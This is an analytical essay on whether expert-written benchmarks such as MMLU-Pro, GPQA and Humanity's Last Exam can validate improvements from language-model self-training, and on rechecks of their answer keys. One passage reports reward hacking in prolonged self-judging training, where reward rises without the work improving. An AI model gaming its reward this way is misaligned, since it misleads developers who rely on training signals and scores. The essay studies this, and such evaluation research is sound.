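# What expert-written benchmarks can show about self-trained language models

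## What is being tested, and what validity means

Self-training is further training of a language model in which the reward, the tasks or both come from the model itself instead of from people. Researchers turned to it because human judgement is slow and expensive, and because few people can judge answers to very hard questions. Developers usually show that a self-trained model has improved by reporting its score on an expert-written test, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, both written or approved by people trained in the subject. A method that avoids human judgement during training therefore still relies on it to show that the training worked. How well the score supports a conclusion depends on how the training works, how the test works, and what the conclusion is.

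### Training with and without known answers

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a given text. In pretraining, developers run the program over a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue any text, including one that begins with a question. Pretraining favours likely continuations, whether or not they are correct.

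Reinforcement learning adds that preference. The model produces several answers to one question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-reward answers more probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the others in its group:

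weight of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question and two match a known correct answer. Those two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to training.

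This example uses a true-answer reward, so someone had to supply the true answer. Yang and colleagues point out that such training still needs people even when the comparison is automatic, since every new question needs a new answer. Self-training replaces the comparison with a number that a program computes from the model's own outputs, lets the model write the questions, or does both. The update formula stays the same and takes rewards as plain numbers, whatever their source. This makes the substitution easy, but it also means that a mistaken reward shifts the model as strongly as a correct one.

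A majority-vote reward treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as the correct one. If five of eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9, each answer of 12 receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, even if 15 is correct. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) as the representative method of this kind.

A confidence reward gives an answer a higher score when the model assigns it a high probability, or when the next-token probabilities are concentrated on a few candidates as the model generates it. According to Yang and colleagues, this can help only if the base model (the model before self-training) already gives good solutions a fair amount of probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct.

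In self-judging, the model writes candidate answers and then scores them under a grading instruction. Papers differ on how reliable this is. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-driven signals as often unstable and prone to drift. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results. Where answers could be checked, rewards from natural-language judgements gave results comparable to training on labels, and letting the model evaluate itself did not noticeably hurt performance. However, prolonged training led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without the work getting better. Stopping early or mixing in a few true answers reduced the problem.

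With self-posed tasks, the model writes a problem, such as predicting what a short piece of code will output. An interpreter then runs the code to determine the correct answer, so the check on each answer comes from outside the model. The reward for writing a problem is often p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This reward is zero for problems the model always or never solves and highest when half the attempts succeed. Other systems pair self-posed tasks with majority voting, so nothing outside the model checks either the problem or the answer.

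### The tests, and who does the marking

Five tests appear often in reports on self-trained language models. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. SuperGPQA extends the graduate-level format to 285 disciplines. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that specialists wrote to be at the edge of current knowledge, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers.

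Yang and colleagues list all five under semi-verifiable and expert-graded tasks. For these tests, "expert-graded" mostly means that experts wrote an answer key and a program marks against it. On a physics question, for example, the program extracts the letter C from the model's answer and compares it with the letter in the key, without a physicist reading the answer. Experts who marked each answer could read the reasoning, give credit for a sound answer that the key omits, and refuse credit for a lucky guess. A random guess on a four-option question is right one time in four.

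Language-model benchmarks are usually scored by machine. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks at six conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching against a listed answer for at least part of their scoring, 13.0% used human ratings, and only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. Machine scoring saves expert time because experts write the answer key once and it can then be used to score any number of models. However, any mistakes the experts make stay in the key and affect the scoring of every later model.

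### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The joint testing standards of three American professional associations, which Shepard (2016) cites as the consensus, define validity as how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score for a particular use. The psychologist Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". For example, a pass in a written driving test is good evidence that someone knows the road signs but poor evidence that she can reverse into a parking space, so only the first conclusion is valid.

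Messick named two ways for a conclusion to fail. A test may be too narrow for the ability people take it to measure, which he called construct underrepresentation. Or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to that ability, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This variance can raise scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or lower them, as when a science test requires a lot of reading. In language models, contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can raise scores in the same way as knowing the passage. A base model can lose marks like a weak reader in the science test if it works out the right answer but writes it in a form that the marking program cannot parse. Training that only corrects the form will then look like a gain in knowledge.

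*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to machine learning. In its scheme, a score and a set of assumptions together imply a conclusion. Whoever draws the conclusion has to state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. One failed assumption can leave the conclusion unsupported even though the score has not changed.

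### Four conclusions from one higher score

Take an invented case. A base model scores 40% on an expert-written test, and after self-training it scores 46%. A reader may use this result to support any of four conclusions:

- the model answers more of these questions correctly;
- the model is more capable in general;
- the self-generated reward caused the gain;
- the training needed no human input.

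The most modest of the four claims is that the model answers more of these questions. It still requires a correct answer key, the same prompt and marking rule before and after, and a difference too large to attribute to chance. How large a difference chance can produce depends heavily on the number of questions. At scores near 43%, the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 percentage points on a test of 200 questions and under half a point on one of 12,000. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for extending the claim to new questions of the same sort: the questions are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one source, and there are enough of them.

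A claim about general capability needs much more evidence. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, the gain must reappear on other tests of the same ability, and the questions must represent that ability. A higher score on held-out questions, meaning those kept out of training, is therefore not enough, although Yang and colleagues write that it establishes a change in capability. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings carry over to other image tests much better than absolute scores do.

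I would not rely on the ImageNet rankings to justify a before-and-after comparison, even though that comparison also ranks two models. The ImageNet rankings compare different methods of learning the whole task, while a base model and its self-trained version differ by one short round of training, which may have changed little beyond the form of the answers.

The two scores alone cannot establish the claim about cause. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) collects rival explanations from earlier work. Gains can come from rewards unrelated to correctness or from contamination, and reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen the model, so that it gives its already favoured answers more often without finding new ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to repeat the training, changing only the reward. One useful comparison run uses a true-answer reward, and another uses a random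 reward, which serves as a placebo because it carries no information about correctness. If the random-reward run also gains six points, the original six-point gain is not evidence for the self-generated reward.

A benchmark score cannot show how much human input went into training, since even a perfect mark on Humanity's Last Exam would be compatible with any amount. The evidence has to come from an account of who wrote the pretraining text, the practice questions, the grading instruction and the interpreter, and who decided when to stop training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the remedy for reward hacking is early stopping, which can easily reintroduce human input because whoever picks the moment to stop needs some measure of quality other than the reward.

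### Independent of what?

Developers often describe an expert-written test as independent evidence. The word covers three separate relations, and a test can have one without the others.

A test is independent of the training reward if its marking does not reuse the signal that drove the training. An expert-written answer key fits this definition well because it does not change with the model's answers. If the key lists 15, it still lists 15 when the model's answers converge on 12. By contrast, Yang and colleagues call it circular to train a model on the verdicts of a language-model judge and then test it with a judge from the same family.

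Independence from the tested models concerns the questions. Contamination destroys it. Reuse does so more slowly, because when researchers try many ideas on one test set and keep whatever scores best, their models gradually adapt to that set. A test maker who discards every question that current models answer correctly also ties the test to those models. TTRL lacks this independence even though its reward is independent of the answer key. It trains on the test questions themselves, using majority votes in place of the key, so the model has practised on the questions that produce its score. Such a result may be a fair measure of how well the method adapts a model to a known set of questions, but it is weaker evidence about questions the model has not seen.

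Independence from the developers depends on who makes the choices, and the people who train a model commonly decide which tests to report, which prompt to use and which checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training) to submit. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that when several benchmarks exist, researchers may pick those on which their models happen to do best. They also cite work showing that research has concentrated on a small number of datasets from a few powerful institutions. Developers can still report results selectively when outsiders write the test. Outside authorship can also add a problem, because developers who did not build the test cannot control, and may not know, whether the conditions for their conclusion hold.

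### Residual expert grounding

Yang and colleagues argue that, for self-trained models, tests like these five "measure transfer under residual expert grounding" and do not measure the independence of the training reward. Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training. Residual expert grounding is the expert judgement that remains in the questions and the answer key after people have stopped grading the model's outputs in training.

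This position is based on a five-level scale of decreasing supervision, which sorts training methods by what people must keep supplying as the model learns.

| Level | Source of feedback or tasks | What people go on supplying |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer, preference or judgement for each training item | Every one of those targets |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator that encodes human criteria | The criteria, and the tasks |
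| L2 | Confidence, agreement among answers, available reference answers, or observable outcomes such as program runs | Most tasks and environments |
| L3 | Tasks and environments that arise or change during training | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions |
| L4 | Feedback, tasks and model that adapt together in a lasting loop | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight |

Majority-vote and confidence rewards belong at L2. Self-judging sits on the border between L1 and L2, because many such methods still start from supervised training, human-written prompts or a grading format that people designed. Self-posed tasks move a method towards L3, though people still built the interpreter that checks them. L4 is an idealisation. The ladder does not account for a model's history, so a method at L3 may depend entirely on human text in pretraining. A high level also does not show that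 a model is capable or reliable.

The source of the reward and the choice of test are therefore separate. A model from L2 or L3 can be tested against answers that experts wrote for each question, much like the targets at L0. A good result is evidence that something the model learned under its own reward carries over to expert-written questions. Yang and colleagues want the reward checked separately, in a way that suits its type, such as comparing confidence with correctness or testing whether majority votes remain stable when the number of samples changes.

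This argument rests on logic rather than an experiment, and its point about the independence of the reward is hard to fault. But describing the tests as measures of "transfer" assumes that higher scores reflect improvement beyond what the model practised, which each study still has to show. Much self-training uses mathematics and code, and MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam all contain mathematics questions. A rise in the overall score can come from those questions alone, in which case the model has improved at what it practised. Distinguishing this from improvement in law or chemistry requires scores broken down by subject and a list of what the training contained.

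## How the expert-written tests are made

The label "expert-written" covers four ways of making a test. Specialists wrote new questions for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Students collected MMLU's questions from existing practice exams. MMLU-Pro reuses about half of MMLU and adds wrong answer options that a language model generated. Specialists chose SuperGPQA's problems from textbooks and websites, and students rewrote them.

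| Test | Year | Questions | Form of answer | Expected score from guessing | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908, with 14,079 in the test proper | Four options | 25% | Practice exams and course questions found online |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 | Four options | 25% | Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | 9.47 options on average | About 11% | MMLU, a website of worked problems, two science datasets |
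| SuperGPQA | 2025 | 26,529 | 9.67 options on average | Just over 10% | Textbooks and websites |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 public | Short written answer (76%) or five or more options (24%) | Under 5% | Nearly 1,000 contributors |

### Where the questions came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The sources included practice questions for the American medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, which many universities use for admission. The answer keys therefore mostly reflect the expertise of the people who wrote those exams. A few keys have a different basis, such as widespread moral intuition for the questions on moral scenarios.

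*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) draws 57% of its questions from MMLU and 34% from a single website of science and engineering problems with solutions. The rest come from TheoremQA and SciBench, two existing collections of university-level problems. All the law, history, philosophy and health questions come from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions come from the website, so engineering scores depend heavily on that site's quality.

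*SuperGPQA* (2025) first relied on students to find source material. Specialists judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and a significant part of the early budget was lost. After that, only people who held or were working towards a PhD could choose sources, and they had to attach a screenshot of each original. They preferred textbook examples with printed solutions. Undergraduates and master's students, mainly from leading Chinese universities, translated the problems into English, turned them into multiple-choice questions and supplied wrong options. Some specialists still trusted the answers on exercise websites, and the team later spent much time and money correcting the resulting errors in the answer key.

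For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited original questions from academics at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Each contributor supplied a question, its answer, a written solution, and their name and affiliation. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion, and reviewers considered only questions that leading language models had failed to answer correctly. The rewards therefore favoured questions that models got wrong, and contributors had no particular reason to cover their field evenly.

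### What the reviewers did

Experts reviewed MMLU-Pro in two phases. In the first, they checked each answer and removed questions that lacked information, needed a picture or did not suit a multiple-choice format. In the second, Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the questions again to find options that were listed as wrong but might be right, and experts examined the options it flagged. In total, the experts recorded 844 incorrect answers, 1,263 bad questions and 2,266 cases where an option listed as wrong was correct. Wang and colleagues trace this last group mainly to options they had generated themselves, so the experts were correcting errors introduced during the test's construction as well as older errors from MMLU.

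SuperGPQA's questions went through three inspections. A program removed those with formatting faults, language models answered and labelled the rest, and specialists then reviewed the ones that looked suspicious. SuperGPQA treated a question as highly suspicious when several models chose the same wrong option, because this can mean the answer key is wrong. The specialists followed GPQA's rules and solved each question with unrestricted web access. In later interviews, they said they had spent more than 30 minutes on each one.

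This uses scarce expert time efficiently, but it checks the answer key unevenly. Suppose the test takes its key from a website with a wrong solution, and the models learned the same solution in pretraining. The models will then agree with the key, so their answers won't prompt anyone to check it. This is a realistic danger, because the makers found that several leading models often reproduced both the wrong answers and the wrong working of certain exercise sites.

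For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers with graduate degrees reviewed each question one to three times and helped its contributor improve it. Organisers and trained reviewers then approved the final selection. The published version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of these produced questions that the models failed to answer, which then went to reviewers. Around 6,000 became candidates and 2,500 entered the public test, while the organisers kept a further private set. The automatic check against the models therefore removed far more material than the human reviewers did.

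### What the human scores show

GPQA's makers designed it to distinguish experts from non-experts. Its name includes "Google-proof" because skilled non-experts should fail even when they can search the web. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that highly skilled and motivated non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly. It also gives an "estimated objectivity" of 74%, based on expert assessment. This figure estimates the share of questions that have an objectively correct answer, so it cannot be compared directly with the 34%.

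If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is:

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the GPQA non-experts either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, they knew (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 12%, of the answers. This model is crude, because real people also rule out unlikely options. But the non-experts had general skill and a search engine, so such a low figure is good evidence that the questions require training in the subject.

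A low non-expert score is weak evidence that the answer key is correct, because non-experts also fail a question whose listed answer is wrong. An objectivity of 74% would leave about 116 of the 448 questions without a clearly objective answer. A low non-expert score also doesn't show that a language model needs long reasoning to answer the question. A fact that an outsider cannot find in an afternoon may have appeared many times in the model's pretraining text. A model may therefore beat the non-experts because it was trained on more text than they have read, because it reasons better, or both.

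Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, but they did not have a group of experts take the test. They used the 95th-percentile score on the original exams where they could find it, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess elsewhere. The estimate therefore describes an imaginary panel with a top candidate in every subject. No single person is likely to match it, and a model that does can be compared only loosely with an actual doctor or lawyer.

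In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues describe a significant gap between the models and the expert human frontier, though their main results table contains only models. The human side of the comparison is based on how the questions were written, with at least one contributor able to give a solution to each. Few of those contributors could have answered many questions outside their own field.

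### Human and model decisions at each stage

People shape a test long before a model sees it, and again when they run it. Language models now take part in many of these stages.

| Stage | What people decide | What models contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Which fields to include and how much weight each gets | Their answers change the balance when easy questions go |
| Wording | What the question asks and what counts as clear | GPT-4-Turbo converted worked problems into multiple choice for MMLU-Pro |
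| Answer key | Which solution or source to trust | GPT-4-Turbo extracted short answers from longer solutions for MMLU-Pro |
| Wrong options | Which mistakes are plausible | GPT-4-Turbo wrote six or more of the options in a typical MMLU-Pro question |
| Validation | Whether the key is right and the question fair | Gemini 1.5 Pro and the SuperGPQA models flagged questions for review |
| Filtering | How hard a question must be | Model answers determined which questions passed |
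| Prompt | Instructions, worked examples, room for reasoning | None in the basic procedure |
| Reading the answer | Which part of the output counts | o3-mini compared answers with the key for Humanity's Last Exam |

A test's choice of subjects affects how much of a model's score comes from skills close to those that models usually practise in self-training. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science made up 18% of the MMLU questions that Wang and colleagues started from, but make up 43% of MMLU-Pro. Part of the increase came from the new sources, and the rest came from the difficulty filter, which removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. The other two recent tests have a similar emphasis, as 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics and 42% of SuperGPQA involves calculation.

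Human decisions in the last two rows can move a score as much as training does. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it had to answer at once and 72.6% on the same questions when the prompt had it reason first. Wang and colleagues also tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that the choice typically moved MMLU scores by 4 to 5 percentage points, and by almost 11 in the worst case. On MMLU-Pro, the typical effect was about 2 points and the largest was 3.74. A self-training gain of 2 points on MMLU-Pro therefore means little unless the researchers used the same prompt before and after.

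Tests differ in how they extract a model's answer. In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt ended with "Answer:", and the program chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability under the model, so every question got an answer. The MMLU-Pro program instead searches the model's written reasoning for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If it finds none, it tries a second pattern, and if that also fails, it picks an option at random.

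Suppose a model reaches the right answer on half of all questions but writes one in five answers in a form the program cannot read. Its expected score is 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 11%, or about 42%. Training that taught it only to use the expected phrase would raise the score to 50%.

Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's model o3-mini to check whether a written answer matches the key, for example when one is a fraction and the other a decimal. Phan and colleagues also tested o3-mini on the exam, and it had the highest accuracy in their early results, 13.4% on the questions without images. This overlap is less troubling than having a model judge quality freely, because o3-mini compares each answer with a fixed human one. But the scores still depend partly on a model, which could add errors of its own by misreading equivalent formulas.

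### Keeping the questions that models fail

Test makers use model failures to keep their tests difficult. The strictness of the rule varies.

MMLU-Pro used the mildest form of filtering by model performance. Wang and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to eight small open models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi families and removed any question that more than four models answered correctly, which eliminated 5,886 of 13,937 questions. SuperGPQA also cut easy questions based on how accurately models answered them.

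Humanity's Last Exam had the strictest screening. Contributors put each question to several leading models. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding options.

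Humans still write the answer key, but these rules make the test less independent of the models it tests, because earlier model failures determine which questions it contains. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low initial scores are "partially by design".

The filter can also distort comparisons between models. If model A can answer questions 1 to 50 of 100 candidates and model B can answer 26 to 75, the two are equally able. But if the makers remove the questions A can answer, only 51 to 100 remain, and A scores 0% while B scores 50%. The distortion is smaller in practice because real filters use several models and real models overlap more, but a model whose strengths differ from those of the filter models still has an advantage over them.

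A further problem for self-training is that models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some questions get into the test because a model happened to fail them once. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason the filter models later scored above zero.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 candidate questions. It can never answer 600 of them, and it answers each of the other 400 correctly 60% of the time. After one attempt at each, the filter keeps the questions the model got wrong, which are the 600 it can never answer and about 160 of the others. On a second attempt, the model will get about 96 of these 760 right, a score of 12.6%. If self-training then sharpens the model so that it always gives its most frequent answer, it will get all 160 right and score 21.1%, although it could already give those answers before the training.

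This case assumes that the filter model and the base model are the same, but they may differ. Even then, closely related models may share some of the same unstable answers. The seven models used to help find suspicious questions in SuperGPQA included Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, so a study that self-trains another Qwen 2.5 model and reports SuperGPQA is using a test shaped in part by a related model. DeepSeek-R1 was also among the seven, and its 61.82% was the highest score reported in *SuperGPQA*. A model used in building the test can therefore still score well, but its score is not independent of the test's construction.

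Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 2% of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key, and no model matched it by accident. All 1,400 would have gone to reviewers and made up almost 11% of the 13,000 submissions they received. The reviewers therefore had a harder job than the original error rate would suggest. Rechecks of the published keys provide evidence of how well they did it.

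In the published results for Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, plus or minus 0.6 points. The organisers caution that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. This applies especially to self-training studies of small models, which are likely to start near zero.

### Who made the tests, and who could see the questions

Researchers at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois made MMLU and published its questions, most of which were already free online. MMLU-Pro came from researchers at Waterloo, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon. Its funding statement lists no funder, but includes thanks to individuals at Google DeepMind and Microsoft for comments. The makers released it under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it, and more than half of its questions had been public in some form since 2020. Developers therefore had access to both tests from the day they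 were published, and to much of the source material before that.

One of the three organisations behind SuperGPQA is ByteDance Seed, the research division that builds ByteDance's language models, which the test can rank. A ByteDance model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, was also among the seven models used to select questions for review. This does not show that the company favoured its models.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, ran Humanity's Last Exam. Contributors' affiliations include Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so employees of AI developers wrote some of the questions. Dan Hendrycks is the first author of the MMLU paper and a senior author of the Humanity's Last Exam paper. The two tests therefore share a designer and, to some extent, an idea of what academic ability is, so agreement between them is not fully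 independent confirmation.

The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect models that had adapted to the public ones. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the test separately because their developers could have seen the questions. On the public questions, OpenAI's o1, released before the test, scored 8.0%, and GPT-5, released after it, scored 25.3%. Most of that rise may well reflect better models, but measuring how much came from access to the questions would also require results on the private set.

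The questions were not entirely secret even before publication, because contributors had to try them on leading models, and using a commercial model sends the text to the company that runs it. This does not establish that any developer trained on the questions.

### An outside standard made from human knowledge

This human work gives self-training an independent check that it cannot supply for itself. Yang and colleagues warn that when a model, the program that writes its tasks and the program that scores it all develop together, they may adapt to one another while performance under independent criteria stalls or declines. A chemist's answer key stays fixed during training, so a fall in the chemistry score can reveal a failure even when the reward is rising.

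The same human content limits what a higher score can prove. The questions in MMLU and SuperGPQA come from textbooks, practice exams and teaching websites, which are also commonly used for pretraining. If a model trains itself by majority vote, it may learn to answer more questions about chemical equilibrium correctly without a chemist providing the reward. But chemists still wrote the explanations the model had read, the problem it solved and the answer that counted as correct. The higher score may only mean that self-training made this inherited knowledge easier to use, so it is poor evidence that the model learned chemistry without people.

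Expert-written tests are also limited to what experts already know. Every question in Humanity's Last Exam needs a known, short answer that other specialists will accept. If a self-trained model found a correct result that no specialist knew, the test would have no question about it, and if the result contradicted an accepted answer, the grading program would mark it wrong. Yang and colleagues note that people may need help from models to judge work that approaches or exceeds expert difficulty. At that point, a fixed answer key written by people can still show whether the model has kept the knowledge that experts share, but testing the new result requires other evidence, such as a proof that a program can check or an experiment that others can repeat.

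## What experts found when they rechecked the answer keys

An answer key that stays fixed during training gives self-trained models an outside standard, but only to the extent that its answers are right. Specialists who rechecked several of these keys reported that the share of faulty questions ranged from about 2% in a sample of MMLU to 42% in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In one part of Humanity's Last Exam, they reported 29%.

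These figures vary in what they count. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates three faults. A question can have several reasonable readings, while the key accepts the answer to only one of them. The key can also be wrong. Finally, a marking program can reject a right answer, for instance when it accepts "4" but not "4.00". The first two faults are key errors, but the third can occur even when the key is perfect.

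### Four estimates for Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agent, Crow, on Humanity's Last Exam, noticed errors in the questions and began checking them. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the review covered the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Crow searched published papers for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part. An answer counted as faulty if peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted it.

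FutureHouse put that share at 29% (with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 points), or roughly 93 questions. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and around 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The organisers concede in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that, because the material was so specialised, they asked reviewers to judge whether a question met the guidelines and did not expect them to verify every solution.

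The organisers had run their own audits before release. Students from leading American universities fully solved a sample of 200 questions. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the student discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on another 200. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions, with a margin of error of about 5 points for a sample of this size.

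The organisers also responded to FutureHouse with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts checked each question, and the review found about 18% of them faulty. When the organisers counted a question as faulty if even one expert dissented, the rate rose to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements.

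A rule that flags a question whenever one reviewer objects will flag some sound questions. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound questions, at least one of them will object to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The organisers report cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. They also say that some questions come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options.

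These are fair objections to the 29%, but the organisers have an interest in a low figure, and the procedure behind their 18% lets the question's author try to persuade the critics. An answer that only its author can defend is a poor basis for marking a model wrong, even though it may well be true.

The largest recheck came in February 2026 from Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen language models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists, most with master's degrees or doctorates, judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. A question passed only if there was evidence that both its wording and its answer were sound. This rule is stricter than FutureHouse's, which required evidence against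 an answer to reject it.

Only 668 questions passed unchanged. If a faulty question looked repairable and was in a subject where experts could reliably check the answer, two outside teams independently proposed repairs, models generated more, and Alibaba's reviewers chose among them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, including some that nobody tried to repair. Neither number is a count of wrong keys, because many of the uncertain questions are in engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often could not tell whether the answer was right, and some of the repaired questions needed fixes only to the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score.

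The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many repairs did matter for scoring. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and separately on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If nothing else changed, then

share of questions changed = rise on the whole set / rise on the changed questions

About a quarter of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed, judging by how much the models' scores rose. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on the whole set and by 38.04 on the changed questions, and dividing the first gain by the second gives 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

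Some of those changes corrected plain mistakes. For a question about a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve behind most eye movements, the original key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Other changes are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. It asked how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was a rate below 1, because different routines on the graphics processor give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory. An engineer who has run such a system could defend the original answer, so the fault looks more like an ambiguous question than a wrong key.

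After the repairs, models did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1's score on the changed questions rose from 8% to 43%, compared with 29% on the whole exam. There are two possible explanations, and the scores can't distinguish between them. These questions may never have been very hard, and may have entered the exam because a wrong key marked right answers as wrong. Models also helped to propose the new answers, so some keys may have shifted towards the answers models tend to give.

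The results show no sign that Alibaba's commercial interest influenced the corrections. Its Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, near the low end of a range from 7.8 to 11.5, and no model overtook another. Still, Alibaba now maintains a corrected version of an exam on which its own models compete, so a study that self-trains a Qwen model should ideally report scores on both versions.

### MMLU, GPQA and FrontierMath

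Error rates look much lower on the older tests. MMLU-Redux is a set of MMLU questions that experts re-examined for flaws. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared it with a separate sample of 1,000 MMLU questions and found 373 in both. The experts had marked 9 of these (2.4%) as flawed. The overlap is small and may not represent all 57 MMLU subjects, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

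The same work tested whether software could find the flaws without experts. The most precise signal flagged two questions, both flawed. A broader combination of signals flagged 11, of which four were flawed, and missed five other flawed questions. Experts can miss flaws too. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a specialist reviewed questions flagged by a statistical signal and found 16 invalid ones missed in an earlier revision. A single recheck is therefore likely to understate the number of errors.

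GPQA's makers measured agreement while building the test. One of them explains on an NYU website that specialists answered one another's questions and matched the author's key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the specialist described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or 74%, GPQA's quoted "estimated objectivity". That figure covers all the questions the makers collected, before filtering, so it understates the published test's reliability.

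Most developers now report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that two specialists answered in line with the key, or that one did and another got wrong through a clear mistake. GPQA's creators estimate that between 74% and 100% of the questions are objective, with the true share probably near the top of that range. A later check supports this. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-annotated solutions, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 validators, 17 of them with PhDs, review GPQA Diamond. They marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable.

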